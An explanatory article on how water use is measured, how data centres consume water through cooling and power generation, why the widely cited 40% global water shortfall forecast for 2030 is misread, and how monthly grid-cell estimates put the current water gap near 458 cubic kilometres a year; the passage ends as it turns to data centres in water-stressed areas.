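# The global water supply gap and the water demand of AI data centres

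## How water use is measured and why data centres need water

A water gap is the amount by which a place's demand for fresh water exceeds what its rivers and aquifers can supply without being depleted. People cover the gap by pumping groundwater faster than rain refills it, or by taking water that river ecosystems need to survive. Farming accounts for most of the demand. In the past few years, attention has turned to a much newer user, data centres, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run online services, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. The computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water. Many of the power plants that supply them also evaporate water.

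*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, found about 8,000 English-language news stories that mentioned data centres and water in 2021, more than 24,000 in 2025, and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026. Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, and current projections put their share at 3% by 2030. Estimates of their water use vary widely, partly because researchers use the same words for different quantities.

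### Withdrawal, consumption and the water gap

Withdrawal means taking water from a river, lake or aquifer, whether or not it later goes back. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. A 100-litre bath withdraws 100 litres but consumes almost none, since the water drains through a treatment works and back to a river. Sprinkling the same amount on a lawn on a hot afternoon consumes most of it.

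Planners need both numbers. Pinheiro Privette explains in *AI and Water* that withdrawals determine permits and the size of pipes and pumps, while consumption determines how much water remains for ecosystems and other users in a drought. Pinheiro Privette also counts water as consumed if it ends up in a different basin (the area of land that drains into one river system) or comes back too dirty to use. According to *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, some companies report that their data centres consume 45% of the water they withdraw and others report up to 60%, with the rest discharged as wastewater.

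Masanet also distinguishes inputs, the water that enters the building, from discharges, the water that leaves it as liquid. Consumption is inputs minus discharges. Inputs can be smaller than withdrawals because water mains leak. American water systems lose about 16% on average, so a utility has to withdraw roughly 119 litres to deliver 100.

Data centre operators report water use in litres or gallons (a US gallon is about 3.8 litres), while hydrologists measure it in cubic kilometres. One cubic kilometre is one billion cubic metres, or one trillion litres.

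Published estimates define the water gap differently. Rosa and Sangiorgio (2025), in *Global water gaps under future warming levels*, compare water consumption with renewable water availability, the water that rain and snow supply to rivers and aquifers. They make this comparison for each month in grid cells about 50 kilometres wide. A gap exists in any month when consumption exceeds availability, so a wet winter does not offset a dry summer. *Sector-specific clean water scarcity and competition under global change* also includes water quality, so a place can have a gap because its water is too polluted for a given use.

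A related measure is water stress, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calculates by dividing withdrawals by the renewable water left after subtracting the environmental flow. This flow is the water that must stay in rivers to keep their ecosystems alive. FAO's *Indicator 6.4.2* page gives a world figure of 17.6% for 2023. The United Nations (2026), in its annual water report, gives a lower ratio of about 10% because it compares withdrawals of around 4,000 cubic kilometres with all of the world's renewable fresh water, some 43,000 cubic kilometres a year. The difference implies that FAO sets aside roughly half of the world's renewable water for ecosystems. Regions differ widely from these world averages. In Northern Africa withdrawals exceed the available supply, while in sub-Saharan Africa they take about 6% of it.

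### World water use by sector

FAO compiles the world's main statistics on water use in its AQUASTAT database. The most recent figures, for 2023, appear in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. In these statistics, "municipal" water use covers households and services.

| Sector | Withdrawals in 2015 (km³) | Withdrawals in 2023 (km³) | Share in 2023 | Change |
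|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 2,883.9 | 2,885.5 | 72% | +0.1% |
| Industry | 640.5 | 599.9 | 15% | −6.3% |
| Municipal | 477.2 | 534.8 | 13% | +12.1% |
| World total | 4,010.3 | 4,022.1 | 100% | +0.3% |

The sectors add up to slightly less than the published totals, and the figures are less precise than they look. The UN Statistics Division warns that countries often underreport industrial withdrawals, which may explain part of the apparent decline. *AQUASTAT Water Data Snapshot 2025* (Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, 2025) reports that FAO sent out 153 questionnaires for the 2022 data and got 63 back. FAO filled the gaps with other official statistics and statistical imputation. The report's 2022 total of 3,855 cubic kilometres excludes desalinated water and reused wastewater, which probably accounts for most of the difference from the 2023 total. None of these tables lists data centres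 separately.

The split between sectors also depends on a country's income. Farming takes about 90% of the water in low-income countries and 44% in high-income ones.

No comparable official table exists for consumption, so the figures come from models. Rosa and Sangiorgio estimate that irrigation accounts for about 90% of all the water people consume, well above farming's 72% share of withdrawals. The share is higher because crops release most of the water they take up into the air, whereas homes and factories return most of theirs through drains. Irrigation's share of withdrawals is also uncertain, and *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* reports published estimates from 45 to 90%. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts irrigation's consumption at about 1,200 cubic kilometres a year based on models that simulate crops and rivers, and about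 1,800 based on studies that add up the water footprints of products. If irrigation is 90% of the total, people consume roughly 1,300 to 2,000 cubic kilometres a year, or a third to a half of what they withdraw.

### How heat leaves a data centre

A data centre has to carry heat out of the building as fast as its chips produce it. In a common design, the heat passes through three circuits, called loops.

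The first loop takes heat from the chips. Either fans blow cool air through the racks (the cabinets that hold the computers), or pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. The warmed air or liquid then flows through a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to a second loop without letting the two fluids mix.

The second loop usually contains chilled water. A chiller, which works like a very large household refrigerator, cools this water so that it can absorb more heat. Its electric compressor moves the heat from the cold side of the machine to the hot side, where a third loop picks it up and carries it outdoors. A device there releases the heat into the air.

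In many conventional data centres that device is a cooling tower. Warm water enters at the top and falls as a spray while a fan draws outside air up through it. Some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away, and the rest collects at the bottom, cooler, and returns to the chiller. Evaporating one litre absorbs about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a tower that shed all its heat by evaporation would lose about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat, including the heat the chiller adds. Evaporation also leaves minerals behind, and the operator must regularly drain some of the water to keep them from building up. The tower needs fresh water to replace both the vapour and the drained water, but only the vapour counts as consumption.

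A dry cooler does the same job without evaporation. Like a car radiator, it keeps the warm liquid inside pipes while fans blow outside air across them to carry away the heat.

Some data centres spray water into the air before it reaches the racks. The water cools the air by evaporating, and is consumed much as it is in a cooling tower. Others save both water and power by "free cooling", in which the operator switches the chiller off whenever the weather is cool enough to make it unnecessary.

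### Why "closed loop" does not mean "no water"

Companies often describe a data centre as "closed loop", meaning that the same liquid keeps circulating, but they usually don't say which loop is closed. A data centre with a closed loop can still evaporate water. The chilled-water loop is closed in every design that has one, including designs with a cooling tower that evaporates water. In a closed-circuit cooling tower, the liquid stays in its pipes while the tower sprays separate water over the outside of them. Some dry coolers also use a water spray in hot weather.

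Even a fully dry system uses some water. The operator must fill the pipes at the start and occasionally flush and refill them, and the air in the computer hall may need humidifying to prevent static discharges. None of the 31 studies that Masanet reviewed included the first filling. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a data centre with 100 megawatts of computers takes 0.47 to 1.5 million litres. That is very little for a building of this size, about as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

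### The trade-off between water and electricity

Dry coolers have usually used more electricity than evaporative ones. A dry cooler cannot make its liquid colder than the air blowing across it, whereas evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air. On a hot day, the chiller in a dry system must release heat at a higher temperature, so its compressor uses more electricity. Evaporative cooling became popular because it was cheap and efficient, but it saved electricity by consuming water.

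AI computers may weaken this trade-off. Their chips use so much power per rack that they are hard to cool with air, so manufacturers are moving to liquid, which can cool the chips even when it is quite warm. Masanet gives the example of a rack that accepts liquid at 45 °C. By a common rule of thumb, a dry cooler needs air about 5 degrees colder than the liquid it produces, so it could serve this rack without a chiller until the outdoor air reached 40 °C. Most climates stay below that most of the time, so the data centre would use almost no water and little electricity for cooling.

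How far this will go is still unclear. Only 22% of organisations use direct liquid cooling, according to a figure Pinheiro Privette cites. Many liquid-cooled racks are hybrids that still use air to cool the parts around the main processors, and a chiller has to take over on the hottest days. However, Pinheiro Privette describes a Microsoft data centre that cools at the chip without evaporating water, which avoids more than 125 million litres of water use a year.

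### Direct, indirect and embodied water use

Besides the water they use directly on site, data centres use water indirectly through the power plants that supply their electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear plants drive turbines with steam, then need cooling water to turn the steam back into liquid. Some pass river water through once and return nearly all of it, slightly warmer. Others use cooling towers, which take in less water but evaporate much of it. Wind turbines and solar panels need hardly any water to run.

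Whether water use is measured as withdrawal or consumption matters far more for power plants than for data centres. American power plants withdraw an average of 11.6 gallons (about 44 litres) per kilowatt-hour and consume 1.2 gallons (about 4.5 litres), according to the OECD.AI article. Across the types of plant that Masanet compares, withdrawals range from 0 to more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour and consumption from 0 to just under 5. Figures for hydropower can be many times higher, depending on how evaporation from reservoirs is counted. Power plants seldom draw on the drinking-water supply, so their water use puts more pressure on rivers and aquifers than on town supplies.

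Embodied water use is the water used to make the chips, the other equipment and the building. Chip factories need large amounts of very pure water. The plant that the chipmaker TSMC is expanding north of Phoenix, Arizona, is expected to need more than 17 million gallons (about 64 million litres) a day. The amount is modest when spread over all the data centres that use the chips. Pinheiro Privette cites a breakdown by the International Energy Agency in which power supply makes up about two thirds of data centres' water consumption, cooling about a quarter and chipmaking about 8%. The OECD.AI article puts the indirect share at 80% or more in many regions. Few studies cover embodied use.

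### The formula

Analysts estimate direct and indirect use from three ratios.

- **Water usage effectiveness (WUE)** is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the computers use. Pinheiro Privette gives an average of about 1.8, and 0.19 for some of the most efficient large sites.
- **Power usage effectiveness (PUE)** is the data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20%.
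- **The water intensity of electricity** is the litres withdrawn or consumed per kilowatt-hour generated. The technical literature calls it the energy water intensity factor (EWIF).

They combine as follows:

*water = computer electricity × (WUE + PUE × water intensity of electricity)*

The first term inside the brackets gives the water used on site. PUE appears only in the second term, because the power plants have to supply the whole building, while WUE is already measured per unit of energy used by the computers alone. The formula excludes embodied water and the water used to fill the pipes for the first time.

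In an illustrative data centre, 100 megawatts of computers running all year use 876 million kilowatt-hours (100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours). With a WUE of 1, the site consumes 876 million litres of water. With a PUE of 1.2, the whole building uses 1.05 billion kilowatt-hours. If power plants consume 2 litres for each kilowatt-hour, they add 2.1 billion litres, which brings the total to about 3 billion litres a year, or 0.003 cubic kilometres. On-site consumption averages 2.4 million litres a day, which is more than the first filling of the chilled-water loop takes.

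All three ratios must refer to the same kind of water use. If the analyst used the American average for withdrawals, 44 litres per kilowatt-hour, the water attributed to power plants would rise from 2.1 billion to 46 billion litres for the same building. WUE has a similar but smaller problem. The Green Grid, the industry group that introduced it in 2011, defined it by "annual water usage", and operators have since reported both water inputs and consumption under that name. WUE and PUE must also describe the same cooling system in the same climate. The WUE of a dry site combined with the PUE of an evaporative one may not match any real data centre. Masanet's full formula therefore calculates water use separately for each type of data centre and each period, then adds up the results.

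The formula also quantifies the trade-off between water and electricity. If the same data centre switches to dry coolers, and its WUE falls from 1 to 0 while its PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.4, it will need 175 million more kilowatt-hours a year.

| Illustrative case, at 2 litres per kWh | On site (billion litres) | At power plants (billion litres) | Total (billion litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower: WUE 1, PUE 1.2 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 2.98 |
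| Dry cooler: WUE 0, PUE 1.4 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

Total consumption falls by about 18%. At the American average of 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, however, generating the extra electricity would consume 0.79 billion litres and cancel nine tenths of the on-site saving. On a grid that runs mainly on wind and solar power, almost all of the saving would remain. The 0.88 billion litres saved on site stay in the local supply, while the added consumption draws on the rivers that cool the power plants, which may be in another basin.

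## The forecast of a 40 per cent water shortfall by 2030

The best-known estimate of the global water gap is that by 2030 the world will have 40% less fresh water than it needs. It comes from *Charting Our Water Future* (2009), which Lee Addams and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey wrote for the 2030 Water Resources Group. The group consisted of McKinsey, the International Finance Corporation (IFC, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies) and seven businesses that sponsored the work: Barilla, Coca-Cola, Nestlé, New Holland Agriculture, SABMiller, Standard Chartered and Syngenta. All seven except Standard Chartered, a bank, sold food, drink or farm supplies, so they depended on farmers having enough water.

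Muller (2010), a former head of South Africa's water department, asked why these companies had gone to consultants and not to water specialists. Muller suggested that one reason might be that specialists have an incentive to exaggerate a crisis to win bigger budgets. McKinsey also had an interest, as it acknowledged that it wanted to build expertise in a new field. The report's main message was fairly hopeful. Addams and colleagues argued that countries could meet all the competing demands for water at a reasonable cost, and they calculated the gap to work out how much water the remedies would have to provide.

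### The sum behind the figure

Addams and colleagues estimated that the world was withdrawing 4,500 cubic kilometres of water a year and would need 6,900 by 2030. They compared the 2030 figure with a supply of 4,200:

*6,900 − 4,200 = 2,700 cubic kilometres, or 39% of 6,900*

They rounded the result to 40%. Both figures in the subtraction depend on strong assumptions, which appear in the footnotes to the chart that McKinsey (2012) later reprinted.

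The model estimates demand from forecasts of population, economic output and farm production. The farm forecasts come from the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington. The model assumes that water efficiency does not improve between 2005 and 2030. A tonne of wheat or steel therefore takes as much water in 2030 as in 2005, and withdrawals rise in step with production.

The supply figure covers only a small part of the water in nature. It includes the water that people could draw from rivers, lakes and aquifers with the dams, wells and canals that existed or were due for completion by 2010. It also includes water that one user returns and another can withdraw. Addams and colleagues excluded the water that ecosystems need and counted only what was available with 90% reliability, or roughly nine years in ten. About 3,500 cubic kilometres of the total is surface water and 700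 is groundwater.

The calculation therefore compares demand in an average year in 2030 with what the infrastructure of 2010 could supply in a fairly dry year. Both choices are reasonable for a planner who wants to know how much has to change, since a city, for example, has to supply its residents in dry years too. But together they make the gap much larger than the shortage anyone should expect in a typical year.

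The world already had a deficit at the start of the forecast. Withdrawals of 4,500 cubic kilometres exceeded the supply of 4,200 by 300, or 7 per cent of withdrawals. The supply figure excluded some of the water people were using. Some of that water came from shrinking aquifers or from the share set aside for ecosystems, and some did not count as reliable because it was available in an average year but not in a dry one.

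The global shortfall is the sum of results for 154 basins and regions. Those that run short in 2030 lack a total of 2,800 cubic kilometres, and those with a surplus have 100 to spare, leaving a net shortfall of 2,700. The surplus is presumably so small because the model counts only water that existing infrastructure can deliver, which leaves out much of the water in rainy regions with few dams or wells.

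If the 154 areas cover all the land outside Antarctica, they average almost 900,000 square kilometres each, which is larger than Turkey. A shortage in one part of an area can disappear when the model averages it with a surplus in another part. The gap also varies widely between countries. Addams and colleagues projected that India would need almost 1,500 cubic kilometres of water in 2030, against a supply of about 740. India would therefore account for more than a quarter of the world's gap. China, with a demand of 818 and a supply of about 618, would account for another 7%.

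### What "business as usual" would leave

Addams and colleagues calculated that the gap would be smaller than 40% if usual practices continued, although many later accounts use the 40% figure for that case. If farms and factories kept improving their use of water at the pace of 1990 to 2004, they would close 20% of the larger gap. If governments kept building dams, wells and canals at the usual rate, the new supply would close another 20%. Closing the remaining 60% would require new policies.

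Efficiency gains would lower demand by 540 cubic kilometres, from 6,900 to 6,360, and construction would raise supply by the same amount, from 4,200 to 4,740. The remaining shortfall would be 1,620 cubic kilometres, which is about a quarter of demand but still equal to about 40% of what people withdraw today. This smaller shortfall matches the phrase "business as usual", whereas a 40% shortfall would require two decades without any improvement in technology or infrastructure.

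### 40% of demand, 64% of supply

The gap of 2,700 cubic kilometres is 39% of projected demand but 64% of supply. Supply is therefore forecast to fall about 40% short of demand, which does not mean that demand will exceed supply by 40%. If it did, demand would be 5,880 cubic kilometres against a supply of 4,200, and the gap would be about 1,000 smaller than the one in the report.

The mistake began in the report's own summary, which describes the demand of 6,900 as 40% above current supply. IFC (2009) repeated it in the press release for the launch, which puts demand at "40% in excess of current supply". The next sentence of the release instead treats the deficit as a share of demand. It says that a third of the world's people would have only half the water they need because they live in basins with a 50% deficit, which is correct only if the 50% is measured against demand.

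Some journalists reported the forecast correctly. Hart (2009), for example, wrote in *Water Demand-Supply Gap Rising At Alarming Rate, Report Shows* that 40% of global demand would go unmet. The incorrect version, that demand will exceed supply by 40%, has nevertheless persisted, probably because it sounds like the same claim.

### How the figure spread

The forecast reached a much larger audience in March 2015 through the UN's annual water report, *Water for a Sustainable World*. Its brochure of facts and figures predicts a 40% global water deficit by 2030, citing the 2009 report and giving no new calculation. The brochure wrongly attributes the deficit to a "business-as-usual climate scenario". In the 2009 report, business as usual left a gap of about a quarter, and the model had no climate scenario because it based supply on historical records of rainfall and river flow. The brochure also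 includes an OECD forecast of slower growth, in which demand rises by 55% by 2050. In the 2009 report, demand rises by almost as much, 53%, by 2030.

The UN Environment Programme presented the forecast with more certainty than its origins justified. In a press release, UNEP (2015) called a 40% shortfall the "unavoidable conclusion" of the UN's report, unless the world managed its water far better. News organisations interpreted the number differently. The Associated Press' *UN warns world could have 40 percent water shortfall by 2030* (2015) correctly explained that the world would have only 60% of the water it needed. DW's *UN warns of global water crisis* (2015) said that demand would exceed the "replenishment" of water by 40%. This is a far more serious claim, and it is wrong, because the projected demand of 6,900 billion cubic metres a year is only about 16% of the world's renewable water.

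A year later, the International Resource Panel, a group of scientists hosted by UNEP, published a report on how economies could grow without using more water. Its figures closely match those in the 2009 report. According to CleanTechnica's *Almost Half Of Global Population Could Suffer Severe Water Stress By 2030*, the panel warned that demand would exceed supply by 40% in 2030, and that governments would have to spend $200 billion a year on water supply, up from $40–45 billion. Addams and colleagues had also put the extra cost of relying on new supply at up to $200 billion a year, more than four times what governments were then spending. A summary of the panel's report on Capacity4dev, the European Commission's website for development work, mentions a 283% rise in demand between 2005 and 2030, the same figure that the 2009 report gives for sub-Saharan Africa. An independent model would be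 very unlikely to reproduce all three numbers, so the panel appears to have reused the old results.

The forecast returned to the headlines in March 2023, when the Global Commission on the Economics of Water published *Turning the Tide* just before a major UN water conference. The Dutch government had set up this commission of scientists and economists the year before. Its co-chairs wrote of "the prospect of a 40% shortfall in freshwater supply by 2030", which is at least a possible reading of the original. The Guardian's headline, *Global fresh water demand will outstrip supply by 40% by 2030*, changed this back to the incorrect version. World Energy Data's *Global water crisis leaves half of world food production at risk*, an article about the Commission's later, 194-page report, contains the same error.

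The Global Commission on the Economics of Water did make a new estimate of water overuse, but it is very different from the 40% forecast. *The What, Why and How of the World Water Crisis* (2023), the Commission's technical review accompanying *Turning the Tide*, estimates how far the world's water consumption exceeds the amount that would leave enough in aquifers and rivers. It puts this excess at 161 to 414 cubic kilometres in 2023, and at 501 to 754 by 2050 if policies do not change. (The review also describes this increase as 30%, but its ranges imply a rise of between 80% and 210%.) The excess in 2023 was between 7% and 18% of total consumption, which the review puts at roughly 2,350 cubic kilometres a year.

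Even the highest estimate for 2050 is less than a third of the 2,700 cubic kilometres that the 2009 report projected for 2030. Much of the difference arises because the 2009 gap concerns withdrawals, and several users can withdraw the same water in turn as it flows back into a river. The Commission's review counts only consumption, as do Rosa and Sangiorgio, who estimate the current gap at 458 cubic kilometres a year. The 2009 gap is larger than all the water that people consume today, so it cannot mean that people will consume 2,700 cubic kilometres more than nature can provide. Readers could easily misunderstand "a 40% shortfall" that way.

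### The forecast and recorded withdrawals

If withdrawals had grown steadily from 4,500 cubic kilometres in 2005 to the forecast 6,900 in 2030, they would have risen by 1.7% a year and reached about 6,100 in 2023, but the FAO total for that year is 4,022.

| Withdrawals (km³ a year) | Starting level in the 2009 report | Steady path, 2023 | Recorded, 2023 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
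| Farming | 3,100 | 4,050 | 2,886 | 4,500 |
| Industry | 800 | 1,260 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Municipal | 600 | 800 | 535 | 900 |
| World total | 4,500 | 6,100 | 4,022 | 6,900 |

The steady path is about 50% above the recorded total and, for industry, more than twice the recorded figure. The exact starting year makes little difference. The model's initial farm withdrawals rely on production estimates for 2010, and a path starting that year still reaches about 5,900 by 2023.

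Part of the difference comes from the model's starting level of 4,500 cubic kilometres, which is higher than any total FAO has recorded since. Comparing growth rates avoids this problem. The steady path rises by 15% between 2015 and 2023, whereas the recorded total rose by 0.3%. The forecast growth was also faster than past growth. According to the Commission's review, withdrawals doubled from about 2,000 cubic kilometres in 1970 to just over 4,000 in 2022, an average increase of 1.3% a year. The review cites a projected rise of only 20 to 30% between 2010 and 2050.

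Addams and colleagues expected efficiency to improve, so it would be unfair to call this a failed prediction. But the gains they allowed for explain only a small part of the difference. Even with gains at the pace of 1990 to 2004, the steady path would reach about 5,800 cubic kilometres in 2023. Either efficiency has improved much faster than before, or food production and industry have needed less water than assumed in the model, or many people have gone without water they would have used.

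The records are not enough to determine which of these happened. FAO's estimates for countries that did not report may miss increases or decreases. Withdrawals also do not measure how much water people need. A farmer whose well has run dry withdraws nothing, so total withdrawals can fall as a shortage worsens.

For the same reason, the gap has not necessarily vanished just because recorded withdrawals of 4,022 cubic kilometres are below the model's supply of 4,200. Spare water in one basin does not help farmers in another. But the records do show that the world is not on course to withdraw anything like 6,900 cubic kilometres in 2030. The 40% figure relies on a demand forecast that was already about 2,000 cubic kilometres too high by 2023.

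### Data centres in the forecast

The 2009 demand model divides water use into farming, industry, and municipal and domestic use. The water that a data centre takes from the town mains would probably count as municipal, and the water that cools the power plants that supply it would count as industrial. The model does not estimate either use separately.

Addams and colleagues expected China to account for 40% of the worldwide growth in industrial water demand, largely because it would build many more power plants. They expected farming to account for 1,400 of the 2,400 cubic kilometres by which total demand would rise.

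No part of the 40% gap can therefore be attributed to AI. It would also be wrong to add data centres' water use to the 6,900 cubic kilometres, because the model already includes a large increase in water for power generation. That increase is not broken down by who will use the electricity, and it would cover some of the power that data centres buy.

### Why a projected gap always closes

Economists have a more basic objection to forecasts of this kind. People cannot use water they cannot get, so a gap between demand and supply can exist only in a projection. By 2030, the gap will have closed in some way. People may have taken more water from aquifers and rivers. Higher prices may have persuaded them to use less and made expensive sources such as desalination worthwhile. Or some people may have gone without, leaving fields dry and factories unbuilt.

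The objection also concerns the word "demand". To an economist, demand is the amount that people want to buy at a given price, and it falls as the price rises. The 6,900 cubic kilometres are the amount of water that the projected economy would require if it used water as it did in 2005, with no price specified. Calling this amount "demand" suggests that people will use that much whatever it costs.

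Addams and colleagues accepted that the gap would close, and argued that the important question was how. Without new policies, they expected countries to use up ancient groundwater, take water that ecosystems needed, or leave some needs unmet and lose the economic and social benefits that water would have brought. On this reading, the 40% gap measures how much the world has to adjust, rather than the share of taps that will run dry, and the forecast is meant to help governments choose a less harmful way to adjust. This answers the objection well, but it gives the number a much narrower meaning than the headlines did.

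Plenty of evidence shows that countries close their water gaps in harmful ways. The Commission's review cites an estimate that aquifers that are being depleted supply almost 20% of the water consumed by irrigation, with more than half of that in India, China, the United States and Pakistan. Farmers in these places are meeting their current demand by reducing the water available in the future.

Prices have had less effect, partly because many governments subsidise water or the energy that pumps it. Australia is often cited as a country that cut its water use. CleanTechnica, citing the International Resource Panel, reports that Australia's water consumption fell by 40% between 2001 and 2009 while its economy grew by 30%. Some of the fall came from better use of water and from trading between farmers, but some was unmet demand, because state governments cut the amount of water that farmers could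 take during the severe drought of those years.

To find a cheaper and less harmful way to close the gap, Addams and colleagues drew up cost curves for India, China, South Africa and the Brazilian state of São Paulo. A cost curve ranks every available measure, such as repairing leaky pipes, changing irrigation methods or building a dam, by its cost per cubic metre of water saved or supplied. A planner starts with the cheapest and works upwards until the measures close the gap. Some of the cheapest measures save more money than they cost. Addams and colleagues estimated that closing the gap worldwide with the cheapest combination of measures would cost $50 to $60 billion a year, about a quarter to a third of the cost of relying on new supply alone.

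The size of the gap determines how far up the curve a country has to go. If the forecast of demand is too high, planners will include expensive dams and desalination plants that nobody needs. The curves also leave out how hard each measure is to carry out. Muller, who thought the approach useful but simplistic, pointed out that the measures that look best on paper are often among the hardest to implement, because they require many people to cooperate or run into weak institutions and political resistance. Changing how millions of farmers irrigate may cost less per cubic metre than building a dam, but a government can build the dam without persuading each farmer.

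## Monthly water gaps and the data centres that lie in them

Most of the 154 areas in the 2009 forecast are far too large to share a single water supply. Rosa and Sangiorgio estimate water gaps month by month in 50-kilometre cells, so a dry valley is no longer averaged with the wet region around it. Their map shows where people consume more water than nature replaces. In 2026 they compared a similar map with the locations of the world's data centres.

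### One cell in one month

A hydrological model estimates how much water runs off the land or seeps into shallow aquifers in each cell, and adds the water that flows in from upstream. Rosa and Sangiorgio then subtract the environmental flow, using a rule that changes with the season. It reserves 60% of the water for ecosystems in months when the river is low, and 30% when it is high. People can use the rest. If they consume more than that, the excess is the gap:

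*gap = consumption − (renewable water − environmental flow)*

Only positive results count. Suppose that 100 million cubic metres pass through a cell in August, when the river is low, and that farms and towns there consume 55 million. The rule reserves 60 million for the river, which leaves 40 million for people, so the gap is 15 million. In February 400 million cubic metres pass through, the rule reserves 120 million, and people consume 10 million of the remaining 280 million. The two months together have enough water, but the August gap still counts because February's surplus has flowed away by then.

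A dam could hold back some of that surplus until August. The calculation excludes reservoir storage, so it can show a gap where nobody runs short of water.

The consumption figures cover irrigation, livestock, power generation, households, mining and manufacturing, and come from four hydrological models. Rosa and Sangiorgio tested their results against earlier estimates for well-studied places, and most are close. For Pakistan they find a gap of 35.8 cubic kilometres a year, against an earlier estimate of 37, and for the Colorado River basin 3.8, against 3 to 4. The match is weaker in California's Central Valley, where they find a gap of 12.8 cubic kilometres, while other researchers have measured a loss of 10 to 11 from all stored water, including 7 to 9 from aquifers. Part of that difference may be water that farmers take from the environmental flow, which harms the river without emptying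 an aquifer.

### A gap of 458 cubic kilometres a year

The world's water gap, summed over all cells and months, averaged 457.9 cubic kilometres a year between 2001 and 2010. Earlier studies of the same kind found 408 to 525. If people consume 1,300 to 2,000 cubic kilometres of water a year in total, between a quarter and a third of that water comes from aquifers, lakes and rivers that cannot sustain the loss.

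Five countries account for 60% of the gap.

| Country | Gap in 2001–2010 (km³ a year) | Added by 3 °C of warming | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 124.3 | 17.2 | 14% |
| United States | 53.8 | 7.4 | 14% |
| Pakistan | 35.8 | 11.7 | 33% |
| Iran | 35.0 | 2.0 | 6% |
| China | 27.2 | 7.3 | 27% |

The basins with the largest gaps are the Ganges-Brahmaputra (56.1 cubic kilometres), the Sabarmati in western India (52.6), the Tigris-Euphrates (34.1), the Indus (28.7) and the Nile (22.2). Within countries, the gap is concentrated in irrigated farmland such as the Central Valley, the High Plains of the United States and the North China Plain.

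*How the global 'water gap' will grow under climate change* (Rosa, 2025) argues that measuring the water gap as a volume is more useful to planners than older scarcity indices. The best known index, the Falkenmark indicator, divides available water by population. It can identify a country as short of water, but it doesn't measure how much people overuse it. A planner who knows the volume can work out, for example, how much desalination would close the gap.

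The volume of the water gap does not account for pollution. *Sector-specific clean water scarcity and competition under global change* projects that worsening water quality will widen future gaps across half of the world's inhabited area. About half of that area would otherwise have enough water.

### Why the figure is a sixth of the 2009 forecast

The 2009 forecast's gap of 2,700 cubic kilometres is about six times Rosa and Sangiorgio's 458, mostly because almost nine tenths of it comes from a projected rise in withdrawals. The deficit at the start of the forecast was 300 cubic kilometres. Rosa and Sangiorgio's estimate describes recent conditions and includes no growth, so it is fairer to compare it with that starting deficit.

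The forecast also measured withdrawals instead of consumption, and it counted as supply only what existing dams and wells could deliver, whereas Rosa and Sangiorgio count all renewable water beyond the environmental flow. Their small cells and monthly steps, however, make the gap bigger, because they reveal shortages that a large area's annual average would hide.

The gap of 2,700 cubic kilometres is a projected need, whereas people actually consumed the 458 cubic kilometres in the other gap, depleting aquifers and rivers. Rosa and Sangiorgio accept that supply and demand eventually balance, and that dry countries can ease the pressure by importing food from wet ones, but they argue that trade alone does not restore depleted aquifers and rivers.

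### How warming changes the gap

Rosa and Sangiorgio used five climate models to project the gap in a world 1.5 °C and 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Climate models often get a region's present rainfall wrong, so the researchers added only the change each model projects between the past and the future to the baseline data.

| Climate model | Change in the gap at 1.5 °C (km³ a year) | Change in the gap at 3 °C (km³ a year) |
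|---|---|---|
| IPSL-CM6A-LR | −3.9 | +88.2 |
| GFDL-ESM4 | +32.1 | +81.2 |
| MPI-ESM1.2-HR | +56.4 | +67.1 |
| MRI-ESM2.0 | +13.3 | +62.5 |
| UKESM1-0-LL | +34.7 | +38.0 |
| Average | +26.5 | +67.4 |

Averaged across the five models, the gap grows by 5.8% to 484.4 cubic kilometres at 1.5 °C of warming, and by 14.7% to 525.3 at 3 °C. The increase at 1.5 °C is uncertain, because the models range from 454.0 to 514.3 cubic kilometres, a spread more than twice the average increase, and one gives a slightly smaller gap than the baseline. At 3 °C all five give a larger gap, between 495.9 and 546.1 cubic kilometres. The models are least reliable for monsoon rain, and three of the five basins with the largest gaps depend on the South Asian monsoon.

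The world has now warmed by nearly 1.5 °C, so the gap under today's climate is probably closer to 484 cubic kilometres than to the 458 that Rosa calls the "current" gap.

In these projections, only irrigation changes with the climate, because crops need more water when the weather is hotter or drier. Every other use stays at its 2001 to 2010 level. Rosa and Sangiorgio chose this to isolate the effect of the climate, so the 525 cubic kilometres are not a forecast of the whole gap in a world 3 °C warmer. They include no growth in water use by cities, factories, power stations or data centres. The baseline doesn't reflect AI's water demand either, since it ends more than a decade before companies began building AI data centres on a large scale.

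Warming narrows the gap in some places by bringing more rain. At 1.5 °C, the Sabarmati's gap falls from 52.6 to 51.2 cubic kilometres and the Nile's from 22.2 to 21.6. The gap in the Columbia basin and the rest of the north-western United States falls by 0.7 cubic kilometres. Nigeria's gap halves at 3 °C, from 1.2 to 0.6. Rosa and Sangiorgio also report that the models agree on a decrease in the Colorado, Great Basin, Niger and Lake Chad basins. However, they count it as agreement when three of the five models show the same direction of change. This is a weak test, because at least three will always match if each model shows either a rise or a fall.

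### One data centre in four

Rosa and Sangiorgio mapped 9,347 data centres worldwide against monthly water gaps. They describe the work in *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas* (2026) and published the study itself in *Environmental Science & Technology*. *Water Footprint and Scarcity Risks of Low-Carbon Fuels* uses the same kind of model for industrial plants in North America and explains the test, which counts a plant as exposed to scarcity in any month when consumption in its grid cell exceeds the renewable water available there.

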